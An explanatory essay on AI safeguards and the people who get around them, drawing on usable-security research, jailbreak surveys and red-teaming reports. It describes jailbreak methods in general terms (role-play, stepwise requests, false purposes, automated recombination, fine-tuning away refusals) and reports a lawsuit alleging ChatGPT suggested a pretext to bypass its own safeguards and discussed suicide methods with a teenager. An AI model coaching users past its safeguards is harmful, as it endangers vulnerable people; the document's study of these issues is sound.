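# Who circumvents AI safeguards, and what that implies for designing them

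## What are AI safeguards, and what counts as getting around them?

An AI safeguard is any measure that stops or discourages a person from using an AI model for a prohibited purpose. The companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, prohibit uses such as building chemical or biological weapons, writing malware and producing sexual images of children. Models learn from a vast amount of text, and some of what they learn would help with these uses, so the companies try to keep users from getting that help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines safeguards more narrowly, as technical interventions by developers. The broader definition used here also includes identity checks and the threat of losing an account.

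Circumvention means getting a model to do what a safeguard exists to prevent, whatever the motive. A nurse who gets an answer about overdoses by rewording a refused question has circumvented a safeguard, and so has a poisoner who does the same. The everyday word is "jailbreak", though people mostly use it for tricks of wording. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, suspects that no provider can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak.

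The safeguards a provider can apply depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers. Users send requests over the internet, and the provider can screen both the requests and the answers and close a user's account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model answers, and then run or alter the model themselves.

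### The layers around a hosted model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a full set of safeguards for a hypothetical developer, which makes it a convenient overview.

Refusal training changes the model itself, so that it declines prohibited requests. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and developers train it to give more of the kind rated highly. Developers also write attacks on their own model and train it to decline them. The weakness is that the model has little besides the conversation to help it judge a request. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* tested three leading models with two requests for the same actions that differed only in the user's stated purpose. All three models refused one and complied with the other.

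A classifier is a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. The developer Clymer and colleagues describe runs one on each request before it reaches the model, and another on the request and answer together before anything reaches the user. The second check matters because a disguised request can look innocent even when the answer doesn't. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company tunes the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities released in June 2026. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that a prompt that gets slightly past the classifiers' boundary is still harmless. The margin also causes more false refusals, meaning blocks on legitimate requests.

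Some requests cannot be sorted this way at all. Security professionals write working attacks on software as part of their job, and criminals write them too. Anthropic writes in its account of the Fable 5 classifiers that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier cannot tell that from the text, so Anthropic blocks such work for everyone until it has better ways to limit access to known legitimate users.

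Identity checks are supposed to supply the missing information. Clymer and colleagues also give them the more modest job of making it hard for a banned user to open a new account. Companies apply these checks unevenly. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on running models, says that OpenAI recommends identity checks to businesses building on its models but does not enforce them. In June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from the model. Anthropic's own checks could not immediately show which users were foreign nationals, so the company blocked everyone until July 1.

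Account bans penalize repeated attempts to get around a safeguard. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports the person to the authorities. Finding a bypass usually takes many failed attempts, so bans increase the time, money or risk involved in finding one. The size of the increase depends on how hard it is for a banned user to come back under another name.

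Patching closes a bypass after someone has found it. The imaginary developer collects jailbreaks from its own logs, the internet and a bounty scheme for reporting them, and retrains its model and classifiers on them every 24 hours. In a real case, Amazon researchers reported that they had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software flaws despite its safeguards, and the order against the model followed. Anthropic trained a new classifier in under three weeks. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more innocent coding work than before.

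Some developers do not patch even publicly known jailbreaks. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, and found that a published jailbreak for its predecessor worked on it unchanged. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that attacks models to test them, reported that low-skill attackers succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain it tried.

Companies combine these layers because each one has gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth and compares it to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers a hole in another.

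### What a download leaves behind

Providers run most safeguards as a service, so a person who downloads a model's weights does not get those safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers, for instance, run on its servers. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, there is no account to ban and nobody checks the user's identity.

| Safeguard | Route it closes or makes costlier | Once someone has the weights |
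|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Plain requests and familiar tricks of wording | Comes with the download, but retraining can remove it |
| Input and output classifiers | Disguised requests, and harmful answers that the model failed to withhold | Gone, unless the user chooses to run one |
| Identity checks | Anonymous use, and a fresh account after a ban | Gone |
| Account bans | Long trial and error | Gone |
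| Patching | Reuse of a method the developer knows about | Old copies stay as they were |

For the safety tests in *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis attacked proprietary models through their makers' own services and ran open-weight models locally with no classifiers. It reasoned that a motivated person would access them that way.

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but a user who wants to remove it can soon do so. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews the older experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred training examples. Researchers have since tried "unlearning", which aims to make a model resist harmful modification, but Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 examples can reverse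 that as well.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more robust, because it leaves less for an attacker to unlock. Bengio and colleagues think it works better against complex harms such as weapon development than against simple ones such as offensive text. OpenAI used some of the newer defences on its open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that even versions it had deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its high-risk capability thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this as progress but considers it uncertain how well such defences work in the real world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) stresses that the risks of releasing a model's weights spread irreversibly, because nobody can recall the copies.

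### Verbal and technical bypasses

A verbal bypass works through what a person tells the model, and requires no special tools or technical skill. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, describes the well-known types in general terms. The user may ask the model to play a character who ignores the rules, or approach a forbidden subject in small steps that each look harmless. Giving a false purpose, as in Irregular's test, is also a verbal bypass.

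A technical bypass needs tools or engineering. The clearest example is retraining an open-weight model, and another is running a program that automatically searches for inputs that get past the safeguards. Some hosted models can be retrained too, because their providers let customers train a private version on their own data. The MAIAM review cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove the safeguards from a closed model.

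The line between verbal tricks and engineered attacks is blurry because verbal tricks can be automated. GAO describes attacks in which two or more AI systems rephrase a harmful request, judge the result and try again until something gets through. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes testers who broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote software that recombined them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. Producing these text prompts took engineering but little money. An attacker using the same toolkit would need about $58 to find an attack that drew harmful information from xAI's Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. Some of the building blocks came from public forums, where FAR.AI estimates a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

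People can download and use a bypass that someone else engineered. Bengio and colleagues note that people have released numerous open-weight models already retrained to do harmful tasks or to drop their safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Altering those models took technical skill, but the people who run them may have none. So "technical" describes how a bypass was made and is a poor guide to its users' abilities.

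### How much a bypass opens

A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works across most prohibited requests in a domain, such as biology or cyberattacks. Definitions differ on how well it must work. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues require a mechanical way to rewrite any question so that the model gives the same answer it would give without restrictions. A method that works on 80% of requests, but gets less detailed answers than the unguarded model would give, meets only FAR.AI's standard.

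When testers announce that they found no universal jailbreak, one may still exist. FAR.AI found none in Claude Fable 5 or in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The two statements are compatible because a failed search rules out only what the testers searched for, and FAR.AI warns that its result certifies nothing.

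Most bypasses give access to far less. Anthropic distinguishes narrow harmful jailbreaks, which release one specific dangerous behaviour, from minor ones, which get only into the safety margin. It classed the Amazon technique as minor after checking that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The US government had taken a report of the technique seriously enough to restrict exports. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a similar dispute in launch week, when a hacker claimed a jailbreak and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one.

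Anthropic has an obvious interest in low grades, but comparing against weaker models is the right kind of check. The Amazon technique was circumvention, because it reached something the classifiers were meant to block. But it seems to have lacked uplift, the extra expected harm that a model makes possible compared with a world without it. Uplift can change even if the model stays the same, which Anthropic illustrates with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

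### Finding, using and harming

Finding a bypass, using one and doing harm with the result are separate acts, often done by different people. A red team is a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Its members show the developer that a method works but do not go on to do harm with it. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced study that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on AI models by testers, but that figure does not measure how many people were hurt.

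The line between authorised and unauthorised testing is not always clear. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper, then an independent researcher, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI and received an automated reply. The report included redacted evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Probing for harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies even when the researcher intends to report the result, so a count of policy violations will include some people who are trying to help.

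People can use a published bypass without having to discover it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can get AI help with troubleshooting weapons and planning attacks. Such training spreads a method to people who would not have found it on their own.

Causing harm takes more than a successful jailbreak. The user must also intend harm and act on the model's output. If a jailbroken model produces many answers and only some of them work, the attacker still needs enough expertise to pick the right ones. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks separately scores how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, how much effort and skill with AI models it takes to apply, how far it carries the attacker beyond existing tools, and how many different tasks it works on. This usefully distinguishes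 skill at prompting a model from skill at attacking a computer, since a person can have one without the other. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system of this type in November.

How much good a safeguard does depends partly on how many people have the skill to get around it and whether they share their methods. If few people have that skill and they keep their methods to themselves, a barrier that stops unskilled attempts will stop nearly everyone. If they post their methods, the average user's skill hardly matters compared with how long a copied method keeps working.

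The other question is whether closing the verbal routes leads capable people to use technical ones. Criminologists call it displacement when a blocked person reaches the same end by another method, provider or tool. Someone blocked by a classifier may give up, or may download a model without one, and the original provider can't see how they use it.

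## Why do ordinary users get around security controls?

Researchers have been asking office workers since the 1990s why they get around password rules, screen locks and email filters. Most of these workers meant no harm, so they are a good guide to well-meaning people who get around AI safeguards.

*Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) found that users undermined password systems, sometimes knowingly, and traced much of this behaviour to how the systems worked and what users did not know. Many security departments in the 1990s thought users were simply careless. The study grew out of the rising cost of password resets at BT, the British telecoms company, as Sasse recounts in her lecture slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*. Staff could not cope with the work that the password policies created, so they got around the policies. They also did not understand the threats.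 The burden feels worse to people who don't know what a rule protects against, because they see only the extra work.

These users were not indifferent to security. An earlier study, *Making Passwords Secure and Usable* (Adams, Sasse and Lunt, 1997), found that people judged how far to follow the rules by how secure they thought the system was, how sensitive the information seemed, and how well the rules fitted their work. They often made these judgements with poor information.

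### The cost of complying

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. Much depended on what each employee expected to gain or lose by complying. The interviews led to the idea that each person has a compliance budget, a limited amount of trouble they will put up with for security, and stops complying when it runs out.

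The trouble that controls cause users includes mental effort, delays, and having to restart a task after an interruption. Sasse adds that perceived trouble matters more than measurable trouble, and that the load builds up across tasks. Her examples include half an hour a day spent logging in and two hours a month spent updating passwords. So people may break a rule that takes ten seconds to follow because of all the other rules they have already followed that day. An administrator who tested each control separately could miss this, because each one could seem reasonable on its own.

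Rather than work around the controls, some people who reach their limit stop answering email from home, turn down a company laptop or avoid working with outside organisations. Sasse also lists resignation as a possible result. A company that counted only workarounds would miss these effects.

Seventeen interviews can suggest how people think about compliance, but they cannot show where the limit lies or how much it varies. The idea is also hard to test if what matters is how burdensome people perceive a rule to be. But unlike the carelessness theory, it predicts that the same person will follow a rule when little else demands attention and break it when a lot does.

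Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, went further and argued that people who ignore security advice are often right to. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, compared the time that advice takes with the time it saves. Let H be the harm to each victim of an attack, and Δp the amount by which the advice reduces a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim. Following the advice is worthwhile only if

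cost of following it < Δp × H.

Everyone who follows security advice spends time on it, but only the few who would have become victims benefit. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours clearing up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year. Even advice that stopped the attack completely would waste more time than it saved if following it took each user a second or more a day.

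Herley applied this to phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to collect passwords. The usual advice was to check the web address. Herley used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss across all users was 2.22 minutes a year. A user who spent one minute a day checking addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average loss. If the advice only halved the risk, it would save 1.11 minutes a year.

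The figure of 164 depends heavily on the assumption that users spend a minute a day. But even one second a day adds up to about six minutes a year, more than twice the average loss. Herley put direct phishing losses in the United States at only $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online, and banks usually refunded their customers.

Herley writes that much of the advice, perhaps most, is beneficial, but that the effort of following it outweighs the benefit to users. The argument doesn't require users to calculate this, because they notice that nothing happens when they ignore the advice. Its weak point is the data. The calculation depends on how often attacks succeed, and Herley complains that for most attacks nobody knows. An average also hides the users who run much higher risks than others, for whom the same minute of effort might be worthwhile.

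Herley's most extreme case was certificate warnings, which browsers show when they cannot confirm a website's identity. Criminals' sites rarely triggered them, because most did not use certificates. Almost all the warnings came from honest sites that were set up incorrectly, and Herley found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. People who see only false alarms have good reason to stop reading them, and false refusals by AI systems could have the same effect.

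### What employees do instead

Users can freely ignore advice, but employees have to go through many workplace controls to do their work. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed interviews of about 50 minutes each with 118 employees of a large multinational company. They distinguished three causes of non-compliance. Some employees do not know about the risk or the rule. Others know the rule but find that following it takes too much time or effort. Sometimes compliance is impossible, because the approved method does not work and the job still has to get done.

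The employees interviewed complained mostly about obstacles, and ignorance of the risks explained little of what they said. All 118 understood that they handled important information, and 108 said they actively protected it.

| Obstacle | Employees who reported it | What some of them did |
|---|---|---|
| A control blocked the task | 53 | 43 used methods outside the rules |
| Following the rule slowed the work | 47 | Moved files on unencrypted memory sticks |
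| IT support or access set-up was slow | 38 | 13 described staff using colleagues' accounts |
| There were too many passwords to remember | 37 | Wrote them down and tried to keep the list safe |
| Access did not adapt when circumstances changed | 28 | One, away for a month, let a colleague into the mailbox |

One employee described a new team member who waited about four months for access to the systems the job required, and got it shortly before leaving. Until then, the newcomer used other people's logins. Following the rule would have meant doing hardly any work. A nurse is in a similar position if an AI model refuses a legitimate question and there is no approved way to ask it.

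Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the security measures that security-conscious staff devise themselves when they think they cannot follow the official policy. For instance, one employee who copied data to an unencrypted memory stick deleted the copy after using it. A count of who complies would record the broken encryption rule but miss the attempt to protect the data.

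The substitutes can be less secure than their users think. Deleted files are often recoverable, and an employee who believes deletion is enough may feel safe enough to carry on for years. Kirlappos and colleagues warn about this false sense of security. They also found that practices varied from team to team because employees learned how to handle security from their manager or colleagues, as 57 of them reported. The three managers in the study had received no security training. Workarounds spread informally too. One employee described a method for getting blocked attachments through the email filter as "the first trick that was taught to me".

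People did follow rules that took little effort. When the company opened a wing with shared desks, staff there could no longer leave papers out, because someone else might use the desk the next day. Twenty employees said that colleagues' reminders or reactions kept them careful. One had a colleague who would turn people's screens upside down if they left them unlocked.

The company's usual remedies, training and punishment, could do little about the obstacles. Training takes more of the time that employees already resent losing. Punishment is impractical when so many people break the rules, and threats deter nobody if the company does not carry them out. Eight employees said they had reported security problems and seen no response. Kirlappos and colleagues conclude that companies should study workarounds, because each one shows where a control does not fit the work.

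Their sample probably makes employees look more loyal than they are. The company advertised the study in its newsletter, the first 120 people to respond got an interview slot, and each participant received the equivalent of $40. Someone who was stealing customer data would have been very unlikely to volunteer. The interviewers also did not press people to confess, so the counts of workarounds are probably too low. Kirlappos (2016) later extended the research in a doctoral thesis covering two large organisations, with 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses. That makes it less likely that shadow security was peculiar to one company, but it does not remove the bias that comes from relying on volunteers.

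### When a stricter rule lowers security

Making a control stricter can backfire if people respond by working around it. *Mismorphism* (Smith, Koppel and colleagues, 2015) describes a hospital where clinicians often walked away from computers on wheels while still logged in, leaving patient records open to anyone who passed. The administrators therefore fitted each computer with a sensor that logged users out when they moved away.

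Clinicians often walk away from the computer to examine a patient, read a device or speak to a colleague. To avoid being logged out each time, they put styrofoam cups over the sensors that detected when they left. Sessions that used to end after a set time now stayed open indefinitely, so the records were more exposed than before the sensors were installed. Administrators might never find out unless they went to the wards and saw the cups.

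Tightening a security setting, such as requiring longer passwords or logging users out sooner, can make a system less secure, an effect Smith and colleagues call "uncanny descent". Administrators assume that a stricter setting will improve security, which would be true if users went on behaving as before. But the setting also changes what users do, and if enough of them respond with a bad enough workaround, security ends up lower than it was.

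Suppose, for illustration, that an abandoned computer stays open for 10 minutes under the old timer. The new sensor cuts this to 1 minute, but a computer with a covered sensor stays open for an hour. Once staff cover more than about 15% of the sensors, computers stay open longer on average than they did under the timer. If a covered sensor left the computer open for only 15 minutes, staff would have to cover nearly two thirds of them to have the same effect. The result therefore depends on how insecure the workaround is as well as on how many people use it.

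In a second example, a university introduced requirements that made passwords hard to remember. Many users stopped trying to remember theirs and reset it whenever they needed it, through security questions whose answers were easy to guess. The strong password no longer protected much, because an attacker could guess those answers instead.

A security officer at a large pharmaceutical company worried that senior executives were sharing their work passwords with assistants, so the officer made them use the same password for their work account and their own salary and benefits information. Security guidance normally forbids using one password for two purposes. But the executives shared their passwords less, because the passwords now protected their own information as well as the company's.

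At one bank, employees routinely logged in as a colleague who had died. At one hospital, the software would not let a doctor leave a record without ordering a blood thinner, even for a patient already taking one. Two doses together could be fatal, so the doctor ordered the second and then went back to cancel the first. These stories are among 296 examples that Smith and colleagues gathered from 285 sources, including interviews, observations and published reports. *Science of Human Circumvention of Security*, a 2015 project report on the website of the research network CPS-VO, describes the fieldwork in medicine. The researchers interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, plus 19 security experts, IT managers and technical staff, and followed clinicians through their working day.

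A collection of workarounds can show that stricter rules sometimes backfire and how, but not how often, because nobody collected the cases in which a stricter rule worked. Smith and colleagues say they aimed to classify examples, not to test a hypothesis. They also describe a change that only appeared to backfire. After one hospital made it easier to record that a patient had received medicine at the wrong time, reports of mistimed doses rose, and managers took this to mean that care had got worse. An AI company that improves its detection of bypasses could similarly mistake a rise in detected bypasses for a rise in bypasses.

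### Who clicks through a warning

Interviews depend on what people are willing to say, but Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used records of users' behavior to count responses to 25.4 million security warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, mostly in May and June 2013. Each warning filled the page and let the user either leave or continue to the website. Some warnings were about sites that spread malicious software, some were about phishing, and the rest were certificate warnings of the kind Herley had dismissed.

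Users obeyed warnings more often than the interviews might suggest. In the standard versions of Firefox and Chrome, they clicked through 7.2% and 23.2% of malware warnings, and 9.1% and 18.0% of phishing warnings, respectively. They clicked through certificate warnings more often, about a third of the time in Firefox and 70.2% of the time in Chrome.

Herley's argument accounts for part of this pattern. Most people heeded the malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always correct, but they ignored more of the certificate warnings, which were often false alarms. The argument doesn't explain why Chrome users ignored so many more certificate warnings than Firefox users did. That was partly because the browsers worked differently. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit, so one person returning to the same site could add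 many clicks to Chrome's total. Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, where people would have been most likely to turn back. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

Akhawe and Felt also asked whether technically skilled people were more likely to continue. The browsers did not record skill, so the researchers used two substitutes for it. One was the use of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers.

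| Share of warnings clicked through | Windows | Mac | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, malware | 7.1% | 11.2% | 18.2% |
| Firefox, phishing | 8.9% | 12.5% | 34.8% |
| Firefox, certificate | 32.5% | 39.3% | 58.7% |
| Chrome, malware | 23.5% | 16.6% | 13.9% |
| Chrome, phishing | 17.9% | 17.0% | 31.0% |
| Chrome, certificate | 71.1% | 68.8% | 64.2% |

Linux users clicked through more often than Windows users on four of the six warnings and less often on the other two. The Firefox certificate figure for Linux is based on only 58 warnings. Linux users have some reason to ignore malware warnings, because little malware targets Linux. But Linux gives no extra protection against phishing, so the phishing figures are better evidence that these users were more willing to take a risk or more confident that they could spot a fake.

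The other proxy for skill was using a "nightly" browser, an unfinished version that changes every day and mostly attracts developers. Nightly users clicked through 54.8% of Chrome's malware warnings, against 23.2% for users of the standard version. For Firefox's phishing warnings, the rates were 25.9% and 9.1%. But the two groups' rates were close for Firefox's malware warnings (7.1% and 7.2%) and Chrome's phishing warnings (20.4% and 18.0%).

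Skilled users may well ignore some warnings more often, but not consistently, and nobody checked how skilled the Linux and nightly users were. Akhawe and Felt suggest that such people may feel safer, be more curious about a blocked site, or find the warnings patronising. Clicking a button takes no skill, so these figures reflect users' willingness to get past a control, not their ability. The pattern could be very different for a safeguard that takes skill to get past.

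The browser records also suggest that slightly raising a control's evasion cost, meaning the time, money or risk needed to get past it, does little to stop people. Chrome required two clicks to continue past a malware or phishing warning, because its designers expected the second to put people off. Firefox required only one, yet Chrome users continued more often. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt think that people decide once, when they see the warning, and then click as many times as they have to. They did not set out to test this, and they allow that a large enough obstacle might still work.

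Repetition seems to matter more than the number of clicks. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of the most common type of certificate warning but only 57.4% of the rarer warnings about expired certificates. About half of the clicks through the common type came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. This is consistent with attention running out as the compliance budget describes, but people may also have had better reasons to trust the sites that triggered the common warning. The browsers could not record which warnings were false alarms.

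### Users who want what the control forbids

Nearly all the people in the interview studies shared their organisation's goals. The company's employees wanted to protect its data, and the clinicians wanted to treat patients. CPS-VO's report calls the clinicians professionals trying to do their work and contrasts them with malicious "black hat" hackers. Many of the people who encounter AI safeguards are like these clinicians, but some want to defraud or injure somebody.

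The findings about burden and repetition probably apply to well-meaning users of AI models too. A programmer or nurse with a deadline has the same reasons to get around a mistaken refusal as a clinician has to cover a sensor. The comparison is weaker when it comes to effort, since covering a sensor takes a few seconds and finding a bypass for a well-defended model can take days.

Herley's argument changes more when applied to AI safeguards. In the phishing calculation, the time spent following the advice and most of the losses from ignoring it are the user's own. When someone uses an AI model to write malware, the losses fall on other people. The user saves time by getting past the safeguard and may lose nothing, so a bypass can be rational for the user and still do great harm. The example of the executives' password suggests giving users something of their own to lose, and the threat of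 losing an account does this to some extent.

The usual remedy for workarounds is to make compliance easier, which works when the user's goal and the control's purpose are compatible. If a hospital lets clinicians log back in with a quick tap of a badge, for example, they have little reason to cover the sensor, and the records stay protected. But a poisoner wants what the control withholds, as do many people who evade censorship or age checks. Making an AI's refusals rarer, quicker and more polite gives a poisoner no reason to accept one.

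## Who gets around AI safeguards, and what do they want?

About a quarter of regular chatbot users in the UK have tried to get an answer that a chatbot had refused them. Most did so for entertainment, out of curiosity about the chatbot's limits, or to find something out. These findings come from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025). Earlier researchers had classified jailbreaks and interviewed enthusiasts, but had rarely measured how many ordinary people try them.

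### How many people try

Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults, selected to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Just over a third used a chatbot at least once a week, and the researchers asked this group their main questions in June and July 2024. They removed people who had rushed or failed a quality check, which left 906 users.

Many people who have jailbroken a chatbot would not call it that. Grosse and Ebert therefore asked people whether a chatbot had ever refused them a task and, if so, whether they had tried to make it do the task anyway. Of the 834 people whose answers they report, 351 had met a refusal, and 231 of those had tried to get past one, about half of them more than once. The 231 are about two thirds of those who had met a refusal and 28% of all who answered. Among all adults, including those who never use chatbots, the share who have tried works out to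 roughly one in ten.

The two-thirds figure probably overstates how stubborn users are. Someone who accepted twenty refusals and argued with one counts the same as someone who argued with all of them. The question also covered both rewording a request and pasting in a jailbreak from the internet, and the results include failed attempts.

Of the 231 people, 129 wanted to explore what the chatbot could do, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. Over a hundred gave more than one reason. Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried (32% versus 16%), but their motives did not differ significantly from women's.

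Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of these cases better than "jailbreaking" does. That description fits people who were playing or testing limits. Those who wanted information are harder to classify, because the survey did not record what information they wanted, and a nurse and a poisoner would have given the same answer. Only two people wrote in other reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

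A survey of this size was very unlikely to find the people that safeguards are mainly meant to stop. If about five million people in the UK have tried to get past a refusal, and one in 10,000 of them means to hurt somebody, 500 of them would be dangerous. A survey that reached 231 of the five million would almost certainly include none of the 500, and any it did include could lie about their intentions.

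Harmless motives can still lead to harm. Grosse and Ebert give the example of a company chatbot with access to customer or payroll data. An employee who is only curious about what it will reveal could end up reading colleagues' salaries.

### Hobbyists and informal testers

Some people try to get past safeguards as a pastime. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. The interviews lasted almost an hour on average, and the researchers asked participants to demonstrate an attack on a model while explaining it.

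The participants included professors, software engineers, a professional security tester, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates and one had dropped out of community college. They did not agree on a name for what they did. The most common was "prompt engineering", but others called it alchemy or spellcasting, and one person compared it to hacking at something with a machete.

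The interviewees' main motives were curiosity, fun and, to a lesser degree, concern about the harm that models might do. One spoke of helping to set good practice in a field that had little of it. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), a review of attacks on models, also lists professional and social motives in its summary of the interviews. Some of the best-known hobbyists stood to gain professionally, because AI companies urgently needed people who could find weaknesses, and the companies' developers were already learning from the hobbyists' posts.

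Inie and colleagues place these people in an older tradition. The program that brought down much of the early internet in 1988 was written, by one account, "simply to see if it could be done". People broke the copy protection on games as a hobby, and early iPhone owners jailbroke their phones to change the background image. Those hobbies mostly required specialist knowledge, but anyone who can write a sentence can try to get a chatbot to break a rule.

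None of the 28 participants admitted to wanting to do harm, but this is weak evidence that jailbreakers in general are harmless. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to crimes. They also studied people who shared their methods openly, and they defined the activity as being without malice. Some participants cared how they came across. One who had talked about wanting to "subjugate" AI systems later asked the researchers not to attach a name to the remark.

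The sample also leans towards men, partly because only four of the twelve women and non-binary people the researchers approached agreed to take part. It dates from the first weeks of a craze, when a jailbreak took little effort and could make its author briefly famous. People who spend days trying to jailbreak a well-defended model in 2026 may have different reasons.

The interviews do show that a person can put a lot of effort into bypassing a safeguard without wanting the forbidden answer. The refusal itself attracted these participants. Hundreds of attempts to extract instructions for a weapon may come from someone who would delete the instructions on receiving them, but in the provider's logs those attempts look the same as a real attacker's.

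### People who want sexual, violent or creative material

Many people want a model to write or draw something that its provider forbids. They include novelists writing gory scenes and adults who want erotic fiction. Their aims are usually legal, and another company might allow the same material. Professionals whose requests a model wrongly refuses also want something legitimate.

Researchers know little about how many people get around safeguards to obtain pornography. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, these people could have chosen any of the three motives, so the results do not separate them from people playing games with a chatbot or looking up facts. Embarrassment probably also leads to undercounting, since few people want to tell a researcher, even anonymously, that they asked for pornography.

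Some of the people who get around safeguards are criminals who make sexual images of children, typically with the modified image models that Bengio and colleagues describe. They seldom need to get past a hosted chatbot's safeguards, so most of them would not appear in surveys of chatbot use or in providers' logs, and their absence there doesn't show that they are rare.

### Young people and people in distress

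Grosse and Ebert surveyed only adults, but 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 have used a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Much of the evidence about how young people get past safeguards comes from lawsuits, which begin only after something has gone badly wrong.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they say he began using the chatbot for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by December. They allege that over the next few months the chatbot discussed suicide methods in detail, sometimes adding crisis resources, and discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

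The family alleges that ChatGPT showed Adam how to get around its safeguards. In March 2025, while answering one of his questions, it mentioned an innocent reason he might have for asking. When it held back on his next question, he claimed that reason, and it answered. By then he had told it repeatedly that he was thinking of killing himself. A system should be less likely to accept a false reason when the user has already given the true one, and the family argues that ChatGPT had the full history.

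According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The software also wrongly gave the last image he sent a self-harm score of zero. But the family mainly objects that no one stepped in after the earlier flags and that the software did not end the conversations. If that is accurate, OpenAI had a classifier that could often recognise the danger but had not connected it to anything that would stop the chatbot from answering.

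In a court filing reported by Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. It also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it and that people he had asked for help had ignored him. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats, which needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 it noted that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

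According to The Decoder, OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

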